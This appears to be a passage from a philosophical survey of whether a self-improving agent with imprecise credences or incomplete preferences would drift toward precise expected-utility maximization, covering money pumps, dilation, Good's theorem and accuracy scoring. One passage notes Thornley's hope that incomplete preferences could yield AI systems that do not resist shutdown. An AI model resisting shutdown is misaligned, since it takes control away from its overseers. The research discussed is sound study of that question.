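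Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turned Thornley's idea into a formal rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent picks any plan that is acceptable to it now and was not strictly worse, at any earlier point, than another plan that is acceptable now. Petersen proved that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss and never passes up a sure gain. The result holds for agents that reason backwards from their predicted choices, even under uncertainty. It also holds for agents that pick the best-looking plan at each step, provided the chances of events don't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

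Petersen's proofs assume precise beliefs, so the preference gaps they cover come from the agent's values and not from a credal set, but the main idea carries over. If a plan maximizes expected utility under one member of the set at the start, the rest of the plan still does so under that member after new evidence, as long as the member gave the evidence nonzero probability. An agent that uses E-admissibility can therefore carry out the whole plan without making a choice that its rule forbids.

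### Do these policies bring completeness back?

Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent with incomplete preferences has an incentive to complete them. They picture the agent as two people, John and David, who share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping. John ranks pepperoni above mushroom and mushroom above anchovy. David ranks anchovy above pepperoni and pepperoni above mushroom. Both want to switch from mushroom to pepperoni, but if they have to switch to anchovy first, John vetoes that trade and David would veto the next one, from anchovy to pepperoni.

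They could do better with a contract. With some probability, John gives up his veto on moving from mushroom to anchovy, and with some other probability, David gives up his on moving from anchovy to pepperoni. They set these probabilities so that they get anchovy as often as before. The only net effect is that they sometimes get pepperoni when they would have got mushroom, and both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. An agent that contained John and David would have a reason to rewrite itself this way, and its new preferences would be complete.

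Unlike a Dutch book, this argument is about what the agent itself would want. Thornley replies that the contract helps only because John and David veto each trade without looking ahead. He suggests the agent should compare whole sequences of trades, reject any sequence if another is better on at least one ranking and no worse on the others, and choose freely among those that remain. Such an agent trades mushroom for anchovy whenever it can see that pepperoni comes next, so it already gets what the contract would give it. Following the same rule in Elga's case guarantees the agent the 5. An agent that can't see the later trade doesn't notice that it has missed anything, so it has no motive to change. A designer who can see further ahead might still complete the agent's preferences.

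Wentworth objected that a real agent may think about the future without knowing which trades it will bring. Thornley answered that such an agent can treat an uncertain series of trades as a lottery and avoid any lottery that is worse than another available lottery. He also showed that committing in advance doesn't always help. Suppose an agent that cannot look ahead has a gap between A and B. Half the time, choosing A would make it miss a better version of A, and half the time, choosing B would make it miss a better version of B. If it chooses A with probability *p*, it misses out with probability 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), which is 0.5 whatever *p* is. Completing its preferences in favor of A or B would not change this probability.

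A harder objection is that the policy itself completes the agent's preferences over time. Each time the agent declines an option, it rules out some later choices it could otherwise have made. Thornley accepts this, but says the process may take a very long time or never finish, depending on which options the agent encounters. He also concedes that such an agent may be indifferent to completing its preferences outright. This is a problem for him because he hopes to use incomplete preferences to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down.

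Wentworth made a similar objection to Petersen's rule, arguing that if the agent chooses a plan at the start and then follows it, it behaves from then on as if it had complete preferences. Petersen answers with the example of a mule that cannot compare hay with water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay. Petersen also proves that some of the agent's choices always remain arbitrary when it meets options it had not foreseen. The proof assumes that if an agent can compare X with Y and Y with Z, it can compare X with Z. An agent with a credal set violates this assumption. For instance, it can rank 10 cents below both the rain ticket and 30 cents, but it cannot rank the ticket against 30 cents.

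The critics are right about behaviour, at least where the agent foresees all its options. An agent that sticks to a plan favoured by one member of its credal set acts like a precise maximizer. So does an agent that always uses the same member to break ties. Omohundro's conclusion was also about behaviour, so this supports him to some extent. But an identical copy of the agent could follow a plan favoured by a different member, and an unexpected choice could again leave the agent with options it cannot rank.

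### Agents with complete but ambiguity-averse preferences

A Gamma-maximin agent has no preferential gaps, so the arguments against it target its aversion to ambiguity instead. They differ mainly in how much foresight they assume the agent has.

In 1988 the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld proved that an agent whose preferences are complete but violate independence can make a series of choices that gives it a lottery it initially considered worse than one it could have secured. Seidenfeld's agent uses a strong form of backward induction, which means predicting one's later choices and working back from them. It assumes it will choose rationally even at points it could reach only by choosing irrationally. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, in *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020), find this implausible, since an agent that has just made an irrational choice has little reason to expect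 rational ones later. They avoid the problem by using sequences in which every recommended move ends the sequence.

The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein assumed no such foresight in their 2009 critique of the literature on ambiguity aversion. Their agent picks the plan it likes best without considering whether it will follow through. New information then changes its preferences, it abandons the plan, and it ends up worse off in every state than it would have been under another plan. Al-Najjar and Weinstein accepted that an agent with foresight escapes this result. The economist Marciano Siniscalchi replied that an ambiguity-averse agent cannot both ignore the paths it didn't take and always stick to its plans, but can reasonably give up one of the two.

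Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, show that foresight doesn't protect the agent. Their argument covers any agent that prefers betting on a familiar proposition to betting on an obscure one, and also prefers betting against the familiar proposition to betting against the obscure one. For example, suppose a Gamma-maximin agent has a credence between 0.2 and 0.8 that a certain planet has life. It can choose between a ticket that pays 100 units if a fair coin lands heads and one that pays 100 units if the planet has life. The heads ticket has a minimum expected value of 50 and the life ticket has a minimum of 20, so the agent prefers the heads ticket. It also prefers a ticket on tails to a ticket on no life, because the minimums are again 50 and 20.

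Now suppose the agent can learn whether the two propositions match, meaning both are true or both are false. If they match, heads is exactly as likely as life. If they don't, heads is exactly as likely as no life. Either way, the agent's credence in heads widens from 0.5 to the range from 0.2 to 0.8. This widening, called dilation, lowers the minimum value of the heads ticket to 20.

In the money pump, the agent holds a heads ticket that carries a charge of one unit. It can pay one more unit to keep the ticket and hear no news. If it declines, it hears whether the propositions match, and then either keeps the heads ticket with its charge or swaps it for a life ticket with no charge. Whatever the news, keeping the heads ticket will then be worth at least 19 and the life ticket at least 20, so the agent will swap. It can predict that declining will leave it with a life ticket, which it now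 values at 20, while paying will leave it with a heads ticket worth 48. So it pays, even though it could have declined and kept the heads ticket without paying the extra unit.

The general proof needs neither Gamma-maximin nor a credal set. If the agent learns that the two propositions match, betting on heads and betting on life are the same bet, so it can no longer prefer one to the other. If it learns that they differ, betting on heads is the same as betting against life, and betting against heads is the same as betting on life. An agent that still prefers betting on heads to betting on life must then prefer betting against life to betting against heads, which reverses its original preference between those two bets. Otherwise, it has lost its original preference for betting on heads over betting on life. So whatever the agent learns, it loses at least one preference for the familiar proposition,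 and an exploiter can charge it to avoid learning whether the propositions match.

Elga and Gustafsson assume that the agent has complete and transitive preferences before and after the news, and that it ignores states its evidence has ruled out. They assume rational choice only at points the agent can reach without choosing irrationally, so the objection to Seidenfeld's backward induction doesn't apply. An agent that doesn't predict its later choices can still be exploited. If it starts with a life ticket plus a small bonus, it will trade this for the heads ticket with its charge, hear the news, and trade back to a life ticket without the bonus.

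This is the strongest of the exploitation arguments, because the agent pays knowingly and its preferences require it to. Its weak point is the assumption that the agent cannot commit to a plan. At the start, the agent's best plan is to hear the news, swap if the propositions match (the tickets then pay the same, so swapping avoids the charge), and otherwise keep the heads ticket. The agent values this plan at 49.5, which is more than the 48 it gets by paying. But if it hears that the propositions differ, it will want to swap anyway. A Gamma-maximin agent then has to overrule its preferences to follow the plan, whereas an agent with preferential gaps can follow its plan without ever acting against its preferences.

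One way round this is to change how the agent learns. The economists Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff developed rules for updating a set of probabilities in which the updated set depends on the agent's original plan, so that the plan stays optimal. The proof by Elga and Gustafsson requires the agent to have one fixed ranking of bets for each piece of news, and an agent that follows these rules has no such ranking.

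A Gamma-maximin agent that foresees this money pump therefore has a motive to change itself. But by its own standards, becoming precise could be worse than paying. A precise agent with a credence of 0.5 in life would value heads and life tickets equally, so it would hear the news and swap in either case to save the one-unit charge. The Gamma-maximin agent values that plan at only 20. It would do better to bind itself, or its successor, to the plan worth 49.5.

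## Would such an agent turn down free information?

In the money pump about life on another planet, a Gamma-maximin agent pays to avoid hearing some news. It may want to avoid news even when nobody is trying to exploit it. A theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967 shows that a precise expected-utility maximizer never wants to avoid free news. A self-improving agent might therefore become precise to make full use of its evidence.

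### Good's theorem

In a 2010 puzzle by the philosopher Roger White, a friend paints over both sides of a fair coin, so that only she can tell heads from tails. She also knows whether some unrelated claim *p* is true. She writes "p" on one side and "not p" on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side, and tosses the coin. To turn the puzzle into a decision, suppose the agent can buy a ticket for 0.4 that pays 1 if the coin landed heads. Before deciding, it can look at the landed coin for free. If it sees "p", it learns that the coin landed heads if and only if *p* is true. If it sees "not p", it learns that the coin landed heads if and only if *p* is false.

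The ticket is worth 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 to an agent that hasn't looked. If a precise agent with a credence of 0.9 in *p* sees "p", its credence in heads rises to 0.9, the ticket is worth 0.5, and it buys. If it sees "not p", its credence in heads falls to 0.1, the ticket is worth −0.3, and it declines. The two labels are equally likely, so looking before deciding has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25.

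Good proved that looking is never worth less than not looking. Let *e* run over the possible answers, exactly one of which is true, and let *EU(a | e)* be the expected utility of act *a* once the agent has learned *e*. Then:

$$\sum_{e}P(e)\,\max_{a}EU(a\mid e)\;\ge\;\max_{a}\sum_{e}P(e)\,EU(a\mid e)$$

The left side is the value of learning the answer and then choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing now. The inequality holds because the act that is best for an uninformed agent is still available after any answer. The best act given the answer is therefore worth at least as much, and this remains true when we average over the answers. Learning is strictly better if there is some chance of an answer that would make the agent want to switch. An agent with a credence of 0.5 in *p* would buy the ticket under either label, so its expected value is 0.1 whether or not it looks.

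The theorem concerns expected value, so an agent can still be unlucky. The agent with a credence of 0.9 might see "not p" and turn down a ticket that would have won.

It also assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, updates by conditional probability, and gets its evidence free. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, explain that evidence is free when learning it changes neither the agent's options nor the utilities of their outcomes. Telling someone how a detective novel ends is not free, because it spoils the reading. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, list further conditions. The agent's choice must not affect which state of the world obtains, the agent must be dynamically consistent (it later carries out the plan it now judges best), and its prior probabilities must add up to one even over infinitely many possibilities.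 Other people's reactions can also make information harmful. An insurer might withdraw an offer if it knows that a customer has seen a test result. So even a precise agent may sometimes have good reason not to look, but an imprecise agent's refusal still needs explaining when all the other conditions hold.

### How looking can widen a range

Now give the agent a credal set in which the credence in *p* runs from 0.1 to 0.9. Every member of the set treats the coin as fair and the toss as independent of *p*. For a member whose credence in *p* is *x*, the credence in heads after seeing "p" is:

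$$P(\text{heads}\mid\text{“p”})=\frac{0.5\,x}{0.5\,x+0.5\,(1-x)}=x$$

After "not p", the agent's credence in heads is 1 − *x*. As *x* runs from 0.1 to 0.9, 1 − *x* covers the same range. So whichever label the agent sees, its credence in heads spreads from exactly 0.5 to the whole range between 0.1 and 0.9.

This is dilation again, as in the money pump about life on another planet. Every possible result gives heads a range that extends beyond the old one at both ends. Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman, who made the first systematic study of dilation in 1993, proved that it can happen only if the members of the credal set differ on what the results indicate. Here, seeing "p" raises the probability of heads under the member with a credence of 0.9 in *p* and lowers it under the member with a credence of 0.1. If heads were independent of the result under every member, the range would not change.

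Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, turned this into an exact condition for credal sets that contain their end points and every mixture of their members. Dilation occurs if and only if, for each result, the event and the result are negatively correlated under every member whose updated credence is close enough to the bottom of the new range, and positively correlated under every member whose updated credence is close enough to the top.

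Whichever label it sees, the Gamma-maximin agent then values the ticket at anywhere from −0.3 to 0.5. It declines the ticket because the worst case is −0.3. It can predict that it will decline, so looking is worth 0 to it. If it doesn't look, it will buy the ticket, which is worth 0.1 to it. It would therefore pay up to 0.1 not to look.

Dilation doesn't always have this effect. If the agent's credence in *p* ran only from 0.45 to 0.55, its credence in heads would still dilate, but the ticket would be worth at least 0.05 after either label, so the agent would buy it. If its credence in *p* ran from 0.7 to 0.9, all the members would favour buying after "p" and declining after "not p". Looking would then be worth at least 0.15, and the agent would pay up to 0.05 to look. A Gamma-maximin agent avoids free information only if it expects the information to change its choice in a way it now considers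 harmful.

### Why the members don't all vote to look

Good's theorem applies to each probability function in the credal set, so an agent using any one of them alone should be willing to look, yet the agent using the whole set refuses. The table gives the expected value of each plan under three of these functions.

| Plan | Credence in *p* is 0.1 | Credence in *p* is 0.5 | Credence in *p* is 0.9 |
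|---|---|---|---|
| Don't look, and buy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Look, and buy after either label | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Look, and never buy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Look, and buy only after "p" | −0.15 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Look, and buy only after "not p" | 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.15 |

The members at 0.1 and 0.9 would both gain from looking if each could decide what to do afterwards, but they would use the answer in opposite ways. Bradley and Steele explain that each member has to consider what the whole committee will do. If the committee follows Gamma-maximin, it will never buy the ticket after looking, so all the members prefer not to look. Bradley and Steele compare the agent to Odysseus, who would most like to stay untied, hear the sirens and remain on the ship, but has himself tied to the mast because he knows he would jump overboard.

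Under E-admissibility and maximality, the agent can't predict its later choice. Whichever label it sees, buying will be better according to some members and declining according to others, so it may do either. Bradley and Steele therefore give looking a set of possible values under each member, one for each way the later choices might go. For the member at 0.9, these values are 0.1, 0, 0.25 and −0.15. Their version of maximality excludes an option only if some other option's lowest value is higher than its highest value according to every member. Not looking is worth 0.1, which is between −0.15 and 0.25, so the agent may look or not.

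The agent may even pay any price below 0.25 to avoid looking, although the ticket is worth only 0.1. By the probabilities of the member at 0.9, paying that price is still no worse than the worst result of looking, which is that the agent buys only after "not p". In Bradley and Steele's own example, the rule permits payments of up to 1.5 to protect a bet worth 1. They find that E-admissibility also permits the agent either to look or to pay not to. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld reached similar conclusions about a problem of this kind in 2008.

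Unlike Gamma-maximin, however, these rules never *require* the agent to avoid free evidence. Bradley and Steele prove this for maximality by applying Good's theorem to one member at a time. After each answer, the acts the agent may choose include the act with the highest expected utility under that member. The member's possible values for looking therefore include the value of choosing that act after every answer. By Good's theorem, this is at least the value of not looking, so the option of not looking can't exclude looking. Bradley and Steele conclude that rationality should rule out only decision rules that require avoiding free evidence.

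That may be enough for a theory of rationality, but a self-improving agent would still want to remove the permission. Suppose it pays 0.05 not to look and then buys the ticket. It ends up with 0.55 if the coin landed heads and −0.45 otherwise. Looking and buying the ticket anyway would have left it with 0.6 or −0.4. The payment makes it worse off in every state, which is the kind of waste Omohundro expected agents to eliminate.

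The problem is more general for agents with complete preferences. After seeing "p", the Gamma-maximin agent prefers declining to buying. Before looking, it prefers the plan of buying after either label, which is worth 0.1, to the plan of declining after "p" and buying after "not p", which might be worth −0.15. Its preference about what to do after "p" therefore depends on what it would do after "not p", which violates independence. Bradley and Steele, following Seidenfeld, show that an agent will pay to avoid some information if it has complete preferences that reverse in this way and predicts its own later choices. They add that, by a 1993 theorem of the economists Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton, an agent cannot have both complete preferences and imprecise beliefs without this aversion.

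This argument for precision is stronger than the coin example alone because it covers every decision rule of this type. But an agent can escape it, as it can escape Elga and Gustafsson's money pump, by committing to a plan or by using Hanany and Klibanoff's plan-dependent updating.

### Is dilation a defect?

Critics regard dilation as a sign that credal sets are a mistake. The agent started with a well-founded credence of exactly 0.5 in heads, and it knew in advance that looking would replace this with a wide range whatever the coin showed. Evidence is supposed to reduce ignorance, or at worst leave it unchanged. If dilation is a flaw, a self-improving agent should fix it, and the obvious way is to adopt a single credence in *p*. It might choose 0.5 by the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when nothing favours one over another.

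Pedersen and Wheeler reply that the critics treat two events as independent when the agent's evidence leaves their relationship open. In one of their examples, someone tosses a fair coin twice, and the second toss may depend on the first in some unknown way. The dependence could range from always matching the first toss to always coming out opposite. An agent that sees the second toss land heads can't tell whether this makes heads on the first toss more or less likely, so its credence that the first toss landed heads widens from 1/2 to the whole interval from 0 to 1. On this view, dilation is the correct response to evidence whose relevance is unknown.

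The painted coin works the same way. The toss is independent of *p*, but the label that shows is not independent of how the coin landed. Once the agent has seen "p", heads and *p* are either both true or both false, so it must have the same credence in each. If it kept its credence in heads at 0.5, it would have to change its credence in *p* to 0.5 whichever label it saw, so looking at the coin would give it a precise credence in a claim unrelated to the toss.

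This reply seems right about belief. An agent that is unsure about *p* should become unsure about heads once it learns that they go together. A critic who thinks the agent should have had a precise credence in *p* from the start needs a separate argument for that. But the reply doesn't justify paying not to look, because the agent can easily ignore the label when deciding whether to buy a ticket, even though it can't consistently ignore it when forming its beliefs.

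Another way to avoid dilation is to change how the agent learns. The philosopher Henry Kyburg recommended always using the most precise estimate the evidence offers, but Pedersen and Wheeler point out that this conflicts with updating by conditional probability. In *Uncertainty, learning, and the "Problem" of dilation*, Bradley and Steele considered changing the updating rule and restricting agents to credal sets that cannot dilate. In their 2016 paper, they say that dilation is not a good reason to abandon the standard rule. A new updating rule could cause further trouble for a self-improving agent, since it would affect all of the agent's beliefs, not just those involved in dilation.

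### Trusting a better-informed self

White's own objection was about trusting one's future credences. Under what philosophers call a reflection principle, a precise agent's current credences should fit its future ones if it is certain that it will update correctly on true evidence. For example, its credence in heads should be 0.7 on the supposition that it will later be 0.7. The agent in White's puzzle is certain that its credence in heads will later run from 0.1 to 0.9. If it should already share that attitude, it can't have a credence of 0.5 in heads, even though it knows that the coin is fair.

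Molinari (2024), in *Deference Principles for Imprecise Credences*, endorses a reply that he credits to the philosopher James Joyce, which is that the range of an agent's credence in heads doesn't fully describe its attitude to heads. After "p", each member of the credal set has the same credence in heads as in *p*, and after "not p", the same credence in heads as in the falsity of *p*. The agent therefore ends up with one of two different credal sets that give heads the same range.

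Molinari therefore defends Identity Reflection, a principle about the entire set. It requires the agent's current credences, on the supposition that it will later have a particular credal set, to match that set. He proves that an agent satisfies this principle if it is certain to update by conditioning on whichever answer is true. This answers White's charge of inconsistency but gives the agent little guidance. In the coin case, the later set reveals which label showed, so the principle requires only that the agent believe after seeing "p" what it now believes on the supposition of "p".

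Sarah Moss proposed a principle that is easier to apply. On the supposition that an agent's later credences in a claim will occupy a certain range, its current credences in the claim should lie within that range. The painted coin case satisfies this principle, since the current credence in heads, 0.5, lies between 0.1 and 0.9. But Molinari shows that the principle can fail when the agent's credal set contains only a few probability functions. If the set has just two members, with credences of 0.4 and 0.6 in *p*, then the agent's credences in heads after looking will be 0.4 and 0.6, which don't include its current credence of 0.5. The principle holds if the credal set also contains every mixture of its members.

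Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, offers a principle about bets, Strong Total Trust, which bears more directly on what the agent should do. He calls a bet desirable if it has positive expected value under every member of the credal set. An agent defers to an expert if, supposing that the expert finds a bet desirable, the agent finds it desirable too. He proves that an agent with imprecise credences always defers to its better-informed self, assuming that every member assigns every possibility a positive probability. If the later self would find a bet desirable after certain answers, then the bet has positive expected value under every member given each of those answers, and therefore also given that one of them is true.

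Molinari also restates the principle as a rule for choosing between two options. The agent picks one as its default and lets its later self switch to the other only if the other is better under every member. If a switch is possible, this arrangement is better under every member than just taking the default. In the coin case, the default is to buy the ticket. After either label, buying is better under some members and worse under others, so the agent doesn't switch and buys the ticket.

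This means the agent should trust its later self's unanimous verdicts. It has no such reason to trust a later choice that depends on the decision rule, such as a Gamma-maximin agent's refusal to buy, because some members would still favour buying. Molinari accepts that supporters of Gamma-maximin may find his notion of desirability inadequate, and that the theorem doesn't restore Good's result, because an agent can defer to its better-informed self in his sense and still be permitted to pay not to become that self.

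### What the agent has reason to change

The Gamma-maximin agent's problem is what it will do after looking. Before it looks, it assigns a value of 0.1 to the plan of buying the ticket after either label, but 0 to what it would actually do. If it had to look, it would pay up to 0.1 to change its program so that it bought the ticket whichever label it saw. If it could choose not to look at no cost, it wouldn't need the change for this bet, since no plan has a worst case above 0.1.

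A more general change would let the agent look at free evidence in other situations too. It could store the choice it would make without the evidence and switch only to an option with higher expected utility under every member. The agent would then never have a reason to pay to stay ignorant. As with the plans that block money pumps, a Gamma-maximin agent would have to bind itself to this policy, while an agent that uses maximality would not.

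The policy's drawback is that the agent ignores evidence whenever its members disagree about how to use it. For the member at 0.9, buying after both labels has an expected value 0.15 lower than buying only after "p". But for the member at 0.1, buying only after "p" has an expected value 0.25 lower than buying after both, so the members don't agree that using the label would be a gain.

Adopting a single credence in *p* between 0.4 and 0.6 would also make the agent buy the ticket after either label. But the agent can get the same result by committing in advance to buy it, without claiming to know more about *p* than it does.

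## Are precise credences more accurate?

An agent might want precise credences for the sake of accuracy, independently of bets or offers of information. Accurate beliefs help with almost any goal, so a self-improving agent would have a motive to drop its credal set if some single probability function were guaranteed to be closer to the truth. To find out whether such a function exists, we need a way to measure how close a belief is to the truth.

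### Scoring a single credence

The usual measure is the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasting. It penalizes a credence by its squared distance from the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. A credence of 0.7 in rain costs 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. An agent whose credence in rain is 0.7 expects a credence of *q* to cost

$$0.7(1-q)^2+0.3q^2=0.21+(q-0.7)^2$$

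The expected penalty is lowest when *q* is 0.7, the agent's own credence. The agent expects a penalty of 0.21 for that credence and 0.25 for a credence of 0.5 or 0.9. A scoring rule is strictly proper if an agent with a precise credence always expects that credence to score better than any other.

Some natural measures fail this test. If the penalty were the distance from the truth, an agent with credence 0.7 in rain would expect a penalty of 0.7(1 − *q*) + 0.3*q* for holding credence *q*, which is lowest when *q* is 1. If the agent could edit its own beliefs, it would then make itself certain of rain. The same formula gives the expected loss of a bookmaker who must name one price for a bet with an expert who already knows the result. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues use this case in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* to explain why de Finetti came to prefer scored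 forecasts to betting prices. The bookmaker does best to name an extreme price, a problem the Brier score avoids by making an honest forecast the best one.

De Finetti also used the Brier score to argue that credences should obey the laws of probability. The agent that will pay 60 cents for a ticket on rain and 60 cents for a ticket on no rain has a credence of 0.6 in each. Its total penalty is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whatever the weather, while credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would always give 0.50. One set of beliefs accuracy-dominates another if it is more accurate in every possible state of the world. De Finetti proved that for any credences that break the laws of probability, some probability function dominates them, and that nothing dominates credences that obey those laws. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, give conditions under which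 other strictly proper rules can replace the Brier score in this result. In 1998 James Joyce recast the argument as one about accuracy itself, with no monetary penalty.

The argument doesn't rule out credal sets, because every member of a credal set can obey the laws of probability. An argument against imprecision needs a measure of the whole set's accuracy.

### Scoring a credal set

Two proposals show why it is difficult to score the accuracy of imprecise credences. Suppose an agent's credence in some claim is the range from 0.1 to 0.9. If we average the Brier penalties evenly across the range, its penalty is about 0.303 whether the claim is true or false. A precise credence of 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.25 either way, so it dominates the range. If we instead score the range by its best member, its penalty is only 0.01 either way, and it dominates 0.5. But by that measure the range from 0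 to 1 is perfectly accurate, although an agent with that range has no opinion about the claim.

Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, rules out both proposals by setting conditions on any numerical measure of accuracy. For precise credences, it must agree with a reasonable measure that changes continuously as the credence changes. Its scores must run from 0 for complete inaccuracy to 1 for complete accuracy. And no belief state may dominate a precise probability function or a set of them, even weakly, by being more accurate in one state of the world and equally accurate in the rest. Defenders of imprecision have reason to accept this last condition, because they think some evidence *requires* a credal set, and it would be strange if evidence required beliefs that others dominate.

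Schoenfield then considers a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0.05 to 0.95:

1. Take any credal set about whether the coin will land heads, and let *r* be its accuracy if the coin does land heads.
2. In that case a precise credence of 0 in heads has accuracy 0, and a precise credence of 1 has accuracy 1. Accuracy changes continuously in between, so some precise credence has an accuracy of exactly *r*.
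3. Now suppose the coin lands tails. If the set were more accurate than this precise credence, it would dominate it. If it were less accurate, the precise credence would dominate the set. The conditions forbid both, so the two are equally accurate.

An agent that cares only about accuracy therefore never needs a credal set, since some precise credence is exactly as accurate however the coin lands. But because that precise credence is no more accurate, the result gives an agent that already has a credal set no reason to replace it.

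Schoenfield's second proof doesn't require measuring the accuracy of a set with a single number, which a defender might call the wrong measure. It allows scores of any kind, provided they depend only on the agent's credences and on which claims are true. A range centred on 0.5 is the same for heads as for tails, so it gets the same score however the coin lands, and so does a precise 0.5. If the range were more accurate in one case, it would be more accurate in both and would dominate 0.5. So the range is never more accurate than 0.5.

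The proof also works in reverse, so 0.5 is never more accurate than the range. This causes trouble for anyone who thinks that accuracy is all that matters in belief. According to what philosophers call the Principal Principle, an agent that *knows* a coin is fair should have a credence of 0.5 in heads. But by these measures, the range from 0 to 1 would be just as accurate. Schoenfield concludes that someone who wants to base the Principal Principle on accuracy must deny that credal sets are permissible when evidence is thin. This problem is less decisive for a self-improving agent, which could keep 0.5 for coins it knows to be fair because its evidence supports that number, without appealing to accuracy.

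### Why no rule is strictly proper for sets

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no continuous numerical scoring rule can make every agent with imprecise credences expect its own credal set to score best. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler's *Scoring imprecise credences* generalizes the proof slightly and lists the conflicting premises.

The difficulty is that a range has two end points that can move separately. Suppose a range starts at 0.2 to 0.6. Its top gradually rises to 0.8, then its bottom rises to 0.3, its top falls back to 0.6 and its bottom falls back to 0.2. The score the range gets if the claim is true changes continuously and ends where it began, so two different ranges along the way must get the same score. One of the two is at least as accurate as the other if the claim is false, and is therefore at least as accurate overall. An agent that has the other range can't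 regard its own beliefs as uniquely best. Precise credences avoid the problem because a single number can't change continuously and return to its starting value without repeating values along the way.

Giving up continuity does not help much. Every small region of ranges contains loops like this one, so the measure would have to be discontinuous in every region, and Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler see no principled reason for that. Letting some scores be infinite does not help either. Joyce told them that he would give up numerical scores for credal sets, perhaps using a set of numbers to measure the accuracy of a set of credences. They reply that this would undermine numerical scores for precise agents too. Someone may be right about the rain in Seattle and wrong about where Munich is, and how to combine the two into one number depends on that person's interests.

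They themselves give up the demand for uniqueness. A rational agent should regard its own credences as rational, they say, but it can accept that others are just as good. They prove that, given a few further conditions, any such measure of accuracy treats an imprecise credence the same as one precise credence within its range. For example, if that precise credence is the midpoint, the range from 0 to 1 always scores the same as 0.5. They don't think this matters, because their case for imprecision, like the argument about the familiar coin and the mystery coin, rests on the quality of the evidence, not on accuracy.

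Others still hope to justify imprecise credences by their accuracy. Konek (2019), in *IP Scoring Rules*, argues that methods using imprecise probabilities work in practice but lack a rigorous accuracy-based justification. His accuracy measures drop the condition that nothing dominates a probability function. According to Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield, in *Dilating and contracting arbitrarily*, these measures suit an agent that cares more about including accurate functions in its set than about excluding inaccurate ones. A crude version would score a set by its most accurate member. But the versions that favour imprecision never allow precise credences, even about a coin the agent knows to be fair. *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence* likewise finds that only some accuracy measures, combined with only some decision rules, recommend imprecision.

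The philosopher Benjamin Levinstein avoids scoring sets in a different way. Builes and colleagues attribute to him the view that an agent with imprecise credences has one precise credence function, but it is indeterminate which one. On this view, the set only describes that indeterminacy and isn't a separate kind of belief with its own accuracy. This may fit people, whose opinions are often unsettled, but it fits a program less well if the program stores every function in the set and uses them all in its calculations.

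None of these positions implies that a credal set is less accurate than every precise alternative. Under Konek's measures, an agent has a reason to keep its credal set if it continues to value accuracy in the same way.

### May an agent sharpen its beliefs without new evidence?

A program that can edit its own beliefs could reduce its credal set to one function, or add functions to a set that has only one. Builes and colleagues ask whether an agent that cares about accuracy may do either without learning anything. They call adding functions "dilating", but this is unrelated to dilation by evidence, so "widening" is clearer here.

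The standard measures of accuracy treat some precise and imprecise states as equally accurate, so they permit both widening a precise credence and sharpening an imprecise one. Doing one after the other can have absurd results. In one example, Delia has a well-supported credence of 0.1 in intelligent life on other planets but would enjoy believing in it. She widens her credence to the whole range from 0 to 1, then sharpens it to 0.9. Neither step makes her less accurate if one set of credences counts as more accurate than another only when every member of the first is more accurate than every member of the second.

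To block this, Builes and colleagues use Horowitz's method of measuring accuracy by guesses. An agent has to answer questions such as "Will it rain tomorrow, or will this fair coin land heads?" It may give any answer unless it considers another more likely. For an agent with a credal set, this means that every member of the set assigns the other answer a higher probability.

An agent with a credence of 0.4 in rain must guess that it won't rain. If it widened its credence to the range from 0.3 to 0.7, it could guess either way. Rain is the worse guess by its current credence, so widening could only make its guesses worse. Builes and colleagues prove that widening always permits some guess that the precise agent considers worse and never permits one it considers better. A precise agent that cares about accuracy therefore has a reason not to widen its credences.

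An agent sharpens its credal set by keeping one member and dropping the rest. It would have reason to object to this only if every member expected the full set to be more accurate on some question than the member it keeps. The kept member never expects this, so the agent may sharpen to any member, though accuracy doesn't require it to sharpen.

This asymmetry gives some support to Omohundro's prediction, though not through the incentive he described. Once an agent has deleted every function but one, updating on evidence never restores the others, and by the guessing standard the agent should not restore them itself. An agent that occasionally sharpened some of its beliefs would therefore become more precise over time, even if precision gave it no advantage. The precise credences it ended up with would depend on which functions it happened to keep.

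Whether the agent would take the first step depends on its decision rule. Builes and colleagues consider a choice among three restaurants. One of A and B is excellent and the other is terrible, while C is reliably good. Suppose the excellent restaurant is worth 10, the terrible one 0 and C 6, and the agent's credence that A is the excellent one ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. E-admissibility permits all three restaurants, since each has the highest expected value under some credence in that range. Sharpening to 0.7 commits the agent to A, which the rule already permitted. Sharpening never leads an agent that follows E-admissibility to choose an option the rule previously forbade.

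A Gamma-maximin agent chooses C, which is worth 6. After sharpening to 0.7 it would choose A, which by its present standards could be worth as little as 3, so it would give up as much as 3 to prevent the edit. Sharpening to 0.5 would be harmless, because the agent would still choose C. But no single probability function reproduces all of its choices at Ellsberg's urn, so sharpening to any one function would change some of its choices. Builes and colleagues accept that ambiguity-averse agents have this practical reason to stay imprecise, but think there are good reasons to reject ambiguity aversion.

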